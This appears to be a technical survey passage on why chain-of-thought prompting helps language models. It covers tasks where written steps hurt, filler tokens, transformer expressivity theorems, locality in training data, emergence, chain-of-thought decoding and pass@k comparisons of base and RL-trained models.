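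The invented model from earlier answers correctly 20 percent of the time with no steps and 95 percent of the time after a sound chain. Suppose further training has made it write a sound chain on 98 percent of attempts with no special prompt. Its score is then 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.5 percent. A perfect prompt could raise the share of sound chains to 100 percent and the score to 95 percent, an improvement of 1.5 points. Without written steps, the score would fall to 20 percent. The chain-of-thought gain, from 20 to 95 percent, is therefore still 75 points, although the prompt now adds at most 1.5.

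Comparing a model's answers with and without the instruction therefore measures what the instruction adds. To measure what the steps add, researchers have to prevent the model from writing any, which can be difficult. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models may ignore an instruction to answer directly. Some researchers get around this by prefilling, though not every company allows it. They write the beginning of the model's response themselves, for instance "Answer:", so that the model produces the answer next.

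### Tasks on which written steps lower the score

Psychologists have well-known tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models and found that writing out steps also made models do worse on three of them.

One task was learning an artificial grammar. The model is given 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them. GPT-4o got 87.5 percent right when it answered directly and 64.4 percent with a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did significantly worse with a chain of thought, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear change. Liu and colleagues also report that the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly.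 They could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning to test it both ways, so some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models.

Another task was to recognize a face among five that all fit the same verbal description. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent when it wrote out steps, and the other five models also scored lower, although for one of them the difference could easily be due to chance.

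The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn all the labels when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With a chain of thought, it kept relying on the feature that worked for eight vehicles and was still getting about eight right after 15 passes.

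Liu and colleagues suggest that language represents some things poorly, such as fine differences between faces, and that explaining a pattern in words favours broad, simple rules over exceptions. The vehicle task supports the second explanation, because reasoning in steps did as well as direct answering when a prompt explicitly told the model to match licence plates. The harm on that task therefore came from what the model tended to write, and a different chain could avoid it. On the grammar task, however, prompts that steered the model toward a more suitable way of reasoning recovered only part of the loss.

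Human performance is a weaker guide to how models do on the other three tasks. Asking people to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true makes them worse at noticing the contradiction, but on one set of such pairs a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2 to 93.9 percent. Written steps mostly helped models choose an apartment from a long list of features, and made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. Liu and colleagues had expected these results because models have read a lot of formal logic, can look back at the whole list of features, and have no experience of handling cups. These explanations are plausible, but they mean that human performance can suggest where written steps might do harm without reliably predicting it.

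More recent results also depend on the task. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the first intuition was right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models failed more often on questions about what other people believe when they deliberated longer. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so length is probably part of the cause, though harder questions may also lead to both longer deliberation and more failures. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) likewise found a "sweet spot" for DeepSeek-R1, beyond which more reasoning can lower its performance.

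### What models solve with no written steps

Frontier models can now do a good deal of arithmetic without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt included ten example questions with answers but no working, and the model had to answer immediately. In a second condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 were placed between the question and the answer, both in the examples and in the test. These filler tokens were the same for every question, so they contained no information about the problem.

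| Model | Nested arithmetic (%) | With filler (%) | Multiplication (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

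Baherwani and colleagues could not prefill the responses of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they warn that their results for these two models may have selection effects. The margin of error on Opus 4.6's score of 91.7 percent is more than three times what 1,000 answers would give, so the score probably comes from far fewer answers. The results for Opus 4.5 are more reliable, and they show that the filler added 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication.

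These gains are surprising given the earlier evidence. A row of dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites later tests in which filler did not help GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. To find out whether this kind of network could use filler at all, Pfau and colleagues trained a very small Llama model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether any three items in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The model learned to do this perfectly with dots before the answer but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

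However, the small model learned to use the dots only when some of its training examples contained written solutions made up of independent sums, which it could later compute in parallel, one at each dot. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which each step depended on the result of the last. Because human reasoning usually does proceed in dependent steps, Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they left open whether larger ones might.

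Larger models have benefited from filler without special training in its use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found in 2025 that recent models improved at mathematics without a chain of thought when the prompt contained filler or repeated the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites another of his results, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that link three facts.

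Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent. The filler helped only when it came after the question, and scrambled sequences helped less than dots or ordinary counting.

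They then tested whether the model was doing anything useful at the dots. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts to recall, and copied the model's internal state at the dots from one question into the other. In 13 percent of cases, the model gave the answer to the question the state came from. Far more often, that answer became much more probable without becoming the model's top choice. The model must therefore have done at least part of the calculation at the dots.

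Filler may work differently in other settings. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no examples in the prompt, and filler still helped after they blocked it from drawing on the question. In that case, the model can't have been using the filler to work on the problem. They also found that some kinds of filler lowered scores when the prompt had no examples but raised them when it had ten.

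The 2022 result therefore still holds for LaMDA, but no longer for language models in general. In some newer models, part of the chain-of-thought gain could come from the extra tokens rather than from their content. That part is probably small, since Baherwani and colleagues note that filler tokens help much less than an explicit chain of thought on the same problems.

### One prompt gives a lower bound

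Let s(θ, p) be the score of a model with weights θ under prompt p. If the model's ability A is the best score it can reach under any prompt in some permitted set P, then for every prompt p₀ in that set

A(θ) = max_{p ∈ P} s(θ, p) ≥ s(θ, p₀)

As with the elicitation claim, the set of prompts has to exclude any that spell out the method. If it does, a single score is only a lower bound on how well the model can do.

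Two models in the tests by Sprague and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their scores on MATH were:

| Model | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3 | 69.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro leads by 15.1 points when the models are asked for direct answers, but GPT-4o mini leads by 7.5 when they are asked for steps. Each model's better score is a lower bound on what it can do, so GPT-4o mini can reach at least 69.6 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro at least 62.1. These bounds don't settle which model has the greater ability, because some other prompt might lift Gemini 1.5 Pro above 69.6. Asking for steps doesn't always give the higher bound, since GPT-4o's bound on the artificial grammar comes from direct answering.

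A measured score can also be too high to serve as a lower bound on a model's ability. Lucky guesses raise the score on multiple-choice tests, and so does training data that includes the test questions. Reporting the best score from many prompts tried on the same questions also raises it, because the best prompt's lead is partly due to luck.

The chain-of-thought gain is the difference between two scores, and a better prompt might raise either one, so the measured gain is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what written steps add. Allowing filler in the direct condition raises Opus 4.5's direct score on nested arithmetic from 45.8 to 57.0 percent, which shrinks its measured gain by 11.2 points. Qwen3-235B's direct score hardly changes. If a model trained on code and one trained without it show different gains, the difference could therefore come entirely from how well the direct-answering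 prompt suits each model.

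## Theory and small-scale models of why written steps help

Prompting experiments show where written steps help, but not why. The steps bring in no outside information, since the model produces them itself. One explanation is that writing steps lets the model do longer calculations than it can do when producing a single token. Another is that a model learns in pretraining how things that appear together are related, and written steps let it connect things that never appeared together. Researchers have proved theorems about both ideas and tested them on small models trained from scratch, whose training data they fully control.

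### A fixed number of layers for each token

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention gathers information for each token from the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network processes the result. The model handles all the tokens in a prompt at once, so a single layer can do a lot of work in parallel. But a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. A model with 50 layers can therefore do only about 50 sequential rounds of work before it outputs a token, however long the question is.

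Writing a token gets around this limit because the model reads the new token at the bottom layer on the next pass. A result that took all 50 layers to compute is then available to the first layer, and the calculation can continue from there. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth" proportional to the length of the chain.

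A row of dots does not have this effect, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed and so carry no result back to the bottom layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to explain why dots did not help LaMDA. The theory is still compatible with the gains from filler in some newer models, because extra positions let each layer do more work in parallel, though they add no layers. This is consistent with the small model learning to use dots for sums it could compute independently of one another.

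### Keeping track of five cups

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to work out their final order.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one new swap, so a model that writes out every row repeats the same easy operation. Increasing the number of swaps to 1,000 lengthens the chain without making any step harder.

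A model that has to answer immediately cannot go through 1,000 swaps one at a time in 50 layers. It could instead merge the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, all in the same round. It could then merge the results in pairs until only one rearrangement was left. This takes 3 rounds for 8 swaps and 10 rounds for 1,000. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list of swaps will still need more rounds than the model can carry out, though the number of rounds grows slowly.

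Some problems that look just as serial have a shortcut. To find the remainder when the sum of a long list of numbers is divided by 7, a model can add the numbers in parallel, because the order doesn't matter. A more complicated shortcut exists for rearranging up to four cups. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that none exists for five, but nobody has proved it.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many gates in the input length n, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of n, as when merging swaps in pairs, but limits each gate to two inputs. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. Tracking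 five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if any problem in NC¹ lies outside TC⁰, this one does. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to put transformers that write no steps inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of tokens a transformer may write before answering. Their central result compares it to a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. If CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with about t(n) written tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, then

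TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

So for any problem the machine solves, there is a transformer that can imitate it at a cost of about one token per step. They also proved limits in the other direction, which give the following picture:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only about log n of memory |
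| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In this theory, short chains add little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem on which log n tokens would help. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer with log n tokens still cannot decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. It can solve this problem with about n² tokens.

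These results rest on some idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the numerical precision inside the network grows with the logarithm of the text's length. To show what transformers can do, they also assume a slightly generalized form of normalization and attention that averages equally over some positions, ignores the rest, and cannot look at the current position. The limits they prove hold without these extra assumptions.

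Feng and colleagues studied two tasks closer to school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers from growing. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer either kind of problem directly at every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. But a transformer of fixed width can write out a correct solution to a problem of any length, using five layers for arithmetic expressions and four for linear equations. They extended this positive result to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and storing their results.

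Li and colleagues assumed that precision stays constant, as it does in practice. Without written steps, such a transformer can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. On long enough inputs, it can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. But with T written tokens, a transformer can solve any problem for which there is a circuit of T gates. In their proof, each token records the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values are its inputs. Attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network computes the output.

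This construction uses a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit built into the transformer's weights. It shows that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to think that training would find them.

The theorems also concern inputs that can grow without limit. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, which might well fit into the dozens of layers of a large model. The theorems are therefore consistent with GPT-5.5 getting almost all nested expressions with five to seven operations right without writing out any steps. For the same reason, they can't fully explain why PaLM gained 39 points on GSM8K. PaLM may have had enough layers to solve many of those problems directly without having learned the weights to do so.

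### Small models trained to write steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks to see what they would learn, including combining a series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy on this task mostly stayed at about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, shallow models learned to do it well. They also learned to square a number repeatedly modulo a prime, which needed only one layer.

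Written steps give a model more correct labels to learn from, which might explain why they help. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the same intermediate results but could not let them read those results back. These models did better than models trained only on final answers. But on the three tasks believed to be inherently serial, they still did much worse than models that wrote the steps and read them, so the extra labels explain only part of the improvement. On addition modulo 7, which has a parallel shortcut, shallow models did well at moderate lengths without reading the steps back, as the theory predicts.

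Feng and colleagues trained models on a million examples each of arithmetic, linear equations and two standard dynamic programming problems. Three-layer models trained to write out their steps were almost perfect at every difficulty tested, even though a solution to five equations took about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent, even with up to five layers. A three-layer model trained on arithmetic with up to 15 operations also did well on problems with 16 to 18, so it had done more than memorize answers. When 30 percent of the training solutions had a step missing and a wrong token, accuracy stayed above 95 percent.

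Both studies, however, trained their models on complete solutions to the task used for testing. The experiments show that training can find useful weights when the data show the full method, but they do not test whether pretraining on ordinary text does so. Feng and colleagues also do not explain how a prompt triggers a chain of thought.

### Connecting things that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look to the training data to explain why written steps help. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. A Wikipedia page on a country usually names its capital, and a page on a city usually describes its climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two facts it has often seen, whereas a direct answer relies on a connection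 it has rarely or never seen.

An invented example with numbers shows how this works. Suppose weather reports mention whether it rained in the mountains (A) and whether the river is high (B), while port notices mention whether the river is high (B) and whether the ferry is cancelled (C). No document mentions both the rain and the ferry. The river is high 90 percent of the time after rain and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The ferry is cancelled 80 percent of the time when the river is high and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then

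P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) × P(C | B)

After rain, the chance of a cancellation is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73 percent. After dry weather, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 percent. If it rains half the time, the ferry is cancelled 48.5 percent of the time.

A model asked directly about the ferry after rain has no document to draw on, and may fall back on the overall rate of 48.5 percent. If it first writes down whether the river is high, it needs only the two relationships it has learned. A single chain gives an estimate of either 80 or 10 percent, depending on what the model wrote about the river, but the average over many chains approaches 73 percent. This average follows the earlier formula over chains, with the state of the river as the chain.

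Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a line, where only neighbours appear together in the training data. They assumed that training also pulls every prediction toward treating all values as equally likely. When two variables never appear together, the data don't counteract this pull, so the best direct prediction contains no information about how they are related. A prediction that goes through the variables in between keeps part of the true relationship, so it is always less biased. The assumed pull toward equal probabilities is a simplification. In practice, the models' predictions often moved toward how frequently each value occurs overall, and the theory doesn't explain why.

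The researchers built ten networks, each with 100 variables that take the value 0 or 1 and influence one another through random links. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from each network. Each sample was a list of lines such as "X42=1" and included only variables close together in the network. The researchers picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each network and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair. They then gave the model the value of one member and asked for the probability of the other's value.

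The models were more accurate when they wrote other variables first, and their accuracy was almost the same whether they or the researchers chose these variables. Irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps. In about 70 percent of cases, the variables that the models chose accounted for the whole influence of one member of the pair on the other.

Two changes to the training data removed most of the benefit of writing steps. When the samples contained nearly all the variables at once, the models learned slowly and writing steps made little difference. When the researchers instead took the small groups of variables from a different network, the variables in a group often had little influence on each other, and the models learned few relationships that they could chain together. Most of the benefit therefore depends on training samples that contain small,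 overlapping groups of variables that affect one another.

When two variables did appear together in training, direct predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. Local data also made learning more efficient. After about 120 million tokens of training, a model that wrote steps very closely estimated the relationships between variables it had never seen together. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its samples included those pairs.

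Prystawski and colleagues consider their results most relevant to prompts without worked examples, because their experiments included none. Their account may explain why "Let's think step by step" can work. If a model has already learned the separate links in a chain of reasoning during pretraining, the prompt only has to make it write down the intermediate steps.

### Joining fragments with the help of an example

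Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested a harder case. They arranged letters in chains where each letter's value follows from the one before. B might be A plus 1, and C might be B plus 2. The training documents contained only short pieces of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters with random values. One document might read A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1, where only A and B belong to the chain. In the test, the model received the first value and had to produce the whole chain, such as A=100, B=101, C=103, without the unrelated letters.

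With no example in the prompt, the models almost never produced the right letters in the right order. When the researchers supplied the correct letters and values up to some point, the models almost always gave the correct next value, which shows that they had learned the links. One example of the full chain with different numbers raised their accuracy sharply, and further examples either did not improve it or slightly lowered it. The training documents had repeated the same letters with different numbers, so the models had learned to follow the order in earlier examples, though never for a complete chain.

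Yin and Wang also varied the lengths of the training fragments and the full chain, and found that models did poorly when the fragments were less than 0.3 times as long as the chain. At 0.3, or three letters for a chain of ten, accuracy with examples in the prompt was close to 100 percent.

The network also needed at least two layers, each with at least two attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side. These are the results for chains of five letters, with fragments of up to three and the best number of examples:

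| Network | Right letters in order (%) | Right value at each step (%) | Whole chain right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 3 heads | 99.6 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 76.8 | 100 | 76.6 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 77.6 | 100 | 77.6 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 2.6 | 100 | 2.2 |

Even the smallest network got the values right, so the extra layer and heads helped with following the order. The network follows the order using two heads. The head in a lower layer records which letters are next to each other. The head in a higher layer then finds where the current letter appeared in the example and copies the letter that came next. Researchers call such a pair an induction head. To calculate a value, the network looks up the value of the preceding letter in the chain. Yin and Wang checked this by changing earlier values and trying to read the changes from the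 network's internal state. In the test chains, they could recover the preceding letter's value 74 to 82 percent of the time and other letters' values less than 5 percent of the time.

The example therefore teaches the model which fragments to join and in what order, while the weights supply the links. By the narrower meaning of "ability" set out earlier, this counts against pure elicitation, because the gain depends on an example that spells out the method for that problem. The models in Prystawski and colleagues' experiments needed no such example. Their training samples named the target variable at the start and then listed related variables until they reached it, so the models had already learned a useful way to continue. Yin and Wang's training documents instead taught a way of continuing that included unrelated letters and stopped short of the full chain. Yin and Wang warn that their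 conclusions may not apply directly to models trained on natural language. Kojima and colleagues showed that large models gain from a general instruction, so these models must have learned much about which step should come next.

The position paper *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint to Imitate* (2025) argues that a chain of thought constrains a model to imitate reasoning patterns from its pretraining data. This is consistent with the small-model experiments, where the links came from the training data. But the models in both experiments also produced correct combinations that never appeared in training, which copying whole sequences would not explain. Imitation is still a reasonable description of how Yin and Wang's models chose the order of the letters.

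### Small errors add up over many steps

A model that has learned the links can still fail to complete a chain if it often gets them wrong. If it gets each of k steps right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability pᵏ.

| Accuracy on one step (%) | Two steps (%) | Four steps (%) | Eight steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 24 | 6 |
| 80 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
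| 90 | 81 | 66 | 43 |
| 95 | 90 | 81 | 66 |
| 99 | 98 | 96 | 92 |

A seemingly modest improvement in single-step accuracy, from 90 to 99 percent, raises the score on eight-step problems from 43 to 92 percent, the kind of jump that Wei and colleagues called emergent. The same arithmetic may also explain why writing out steps made the smallest models worse. A model that gets 70 percent of steps right would complete only 6 percent of eight-step chains correctly. If it could guess 10 percent of the answers directly, writing out the steps would lower its score by 4 points.

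Errors are not independent in practice, which makes the jump less steep. Suppose a model is 99 percent accurate per step on half the problems and 81 percent accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 90 percent, but it solves about 55 percent of the eight-step problems instead of 43 percent. A model that corrects its mistakes can also do better than the formula predicts. Even if every step in a chain is correct, the chain can be wrong because it omits a step.

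### Emergence and pretraining loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and others later argued that many such jumps result from how researchers score answers. An all-or-nothing score hides gradual improvement, as in the table above.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of text from the same English and Chinese corpus, then tested them on 12 benchmarks.

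Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it and two collections of exam questions), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 11 percent. The pattern held for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, while smaller runs of up to 500 billion tokens never got far below a loss of 2.2.

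This helps explain why the 100-billion-parameter threshold of 2022 no longer holds. A small model trained on enough text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less. But Du and colleagues tested GSM8K only with worked solutions in the prompt, so their curves show when the score with written steps starts to rise but don't measure the chain-of-thought gain.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring. On the exam questions, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can improve gradually, and still found the threshold. This is good evidence against Schaeffer's explanation for those two benchmarks. They did not report a similar test for GSM8K, where a model has to get several steps right in a row, so compounding errors could still explain much of the jump on that benchmark.

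### What this means for the code hypothesis

The expressivity theorems hold for a transformer whatever data it was trained on, so they can't show that training on code has a special benefit. If one kind of data does make a model better at using written steps, the explanation must lie in what the model learns during training.

The locality account is more useful here because it describes the data a model needs: closely related things should appear together, in overlapping groups. Code fits this description well. A program may define a variable on one line and use it on the next, or call a function that another file defines. But encyclopedia articles, textbooks and proofs also fit it, and the example about Paris comes from Wikipedia. On this account, code could help if it has more of this structure than the text it replaces, but other text with the same structure should help just as much. Merely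 resembling code should not help, so regrouping the lines of programs to put unrelated lines together should remove the benefit.

Source code also tends to leave out the intermediate results that a chain of thought includes. A program may multiply a price by a quantity and then add tax without stating the result of either operation. Nye and colleagues had to run programs to obtain the intermediate values for their scratchpads. A worked solution in a mathematics textbook gives both the operations and the results, so it is a closer model for a written chain of thought.

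The small models trained by Prystawski and colleagues and by Yin and Wang learned to benefit from written steps without seeing any programs, although lines such as "X42=1" look like assignments in code. So a transformer does not need code to benefit from intermediate steps on simple artificial tasks. These experiments do not test whether it needs code for word problems in ordinary language.

The code hypothesis also depends on transfer, because training on programs would have to help a model reason about everyday things such as cookies and tennis balls. Feng, Li, Prystawski, Yin and their colleagues tested each model on the same artificial task or network it was trained on. Their results explain how a model can chain together relationships it has learned, but they provide no evidence that training on one kind of chain improves performance on another.

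Pretraining loss can't settle the matter either. Du and colleagues caution that losses measured on different corpora are not directly comparable. If code is easier to predict than prose, adding code will lower the average loss even if the model predicts prose no better. They suggest evaluating all models on the same public text and adjusting for differences in vocabulary. That would make the losses comparable, but might not show which model reasons better. Du and colleagues cite Shin and others, who found that among models pretrained on different corpora, one that predicts text better does not always learn better from examples in its prompt.

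## Drawing out reasoning without a prompt

Every prompt adds text, so a gain from prompting could come partly from what the model learns from that text. Researchers have therefore looked for chains of thought in base models by other means. They have changed the method for picking tokens from the model's probabilities, sampled hundreds of answers to the same question, and altered the model's internal state while it writes. They have also compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, to see whether that training adds a new ability or draws out one the base model already had.

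### Starting with a less likely word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models each question in the form "Q: … A:", with no examples or instructions. Greedy decoding would start the answer with only the most probable token. They instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each, which produced ten answers per question.

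One GSM8K problem asks what Kylar pays for 16 glasses if a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60 percent of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large incorrectly answered $60 when it started from its most probable first token. Several other first tokens also led straight to 60. But the tenth most probable token led to a response that began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses" and worked through the problem to the correct answer, $64.

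The program still has to pick one of the ten answers without knowing which is right. Wang and Zhou noticed that a model is usually more certain of its answer after writing steps. They measured this certainty as

Δ = (1/|A|) Σ_{t∈A} [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

where A is the set of tokens in the final answer, |A| is their number, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at position t. For Kylar's glasses, Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for $64. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, the answer with the highest Δ came with a chain of thought 88 percent of the time.

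Chain-of-thought decoding combines the two steps, branching at the first token and then choosing the answer with the highest Δ. Wang and Zhou compared it with other ways of choosing, on those 100 problems and on questions such as "Was Nicolas Cage born in an even or odd year?" These are the scores for PaLM-2 Large:

| How the program chooses the answer | GSM8K, first 100 (%) | Odd or even year (%) |
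|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one answer | 44 | 57 |
| Most probable of ten | 37 | 55 |
| Most probable of ten, adjusted for length | 51 | 57 |
| Highest Δ of ten | 72 | 95 |

Chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy on the full GSM8K test set from 34.8 to 63.2 percent for PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9 to 25.1 percent for Mistral-7B, a much smaller base model. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored only slightly higher than the 63.2 percent, at 67.8 percent.

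Ordinary sampling did not have this effect. When Wang and Zhou drew ten random answers and took the most common one, PaLM-2 Large scored 40.6 percent and Mistral-7B 12.9 percent. Most samples began with a direct answer, as greedy decoding does. In terms of the earlier formula, P(c | q) was small for useful chains, but P(a | q, c) was high once the model had written one, as the elicitation claim predicts. The result is also harder to attribute to teaching than a gain from worked examples, because the program chooses among the answers using only the model's own probabilities.

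The method drew out much less reasoning on artificial tasks. PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 70 to 94 percent with two coin flips, but only from 53 to 57 percent with three and from 48 to 55 percent with four. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, it rose from 0 to 16 percent. The model often did arithmetic from left to right instead of following the order of operations, and on coin flips it lost track of the coin's state. Wang and Zhou found correct chains when a solution took one or two steps, but rarely when it took three or more. They conclude that on such tasks worked examples do teach the model a procedure. However, the method searched only ten branches at one position, so a chain it missed may still have some probability.

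### Many attempts at one problem

A more thorough search draws many samples and checks whether any of them is right. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose 2 percent of a model's samples contain a chain of thought that solves a given problem. One attempt will almost always fail. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 28 percent, and with 256 it is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent.

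Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives the share of a benchmark that the model can solve within k attempts. This measures a model's range rather than its usefulness, since a user with 256 different answers still has to recognize the right one.

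### Base models against their trained versions

Developers make most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better solutions more probable. In GRPO, a widely used version, the weight on solution i is

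Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight solutions to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets a weight of 1.73, which makes it more probable, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes it less probable. If all eight are wrong, they get a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The training therefore depends on right solutions that the model already writes occasionally, although many small changes could add up to something it would almost never have written before.

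Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to find out which of these happens. They gave each base model and its trained version the same prompts, with no worked examples. Some of these prompts did ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the test varies the number of attempts and not the presence of an instruction. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 hard problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They tested it on other problems from the same set and on MATH-500:

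| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

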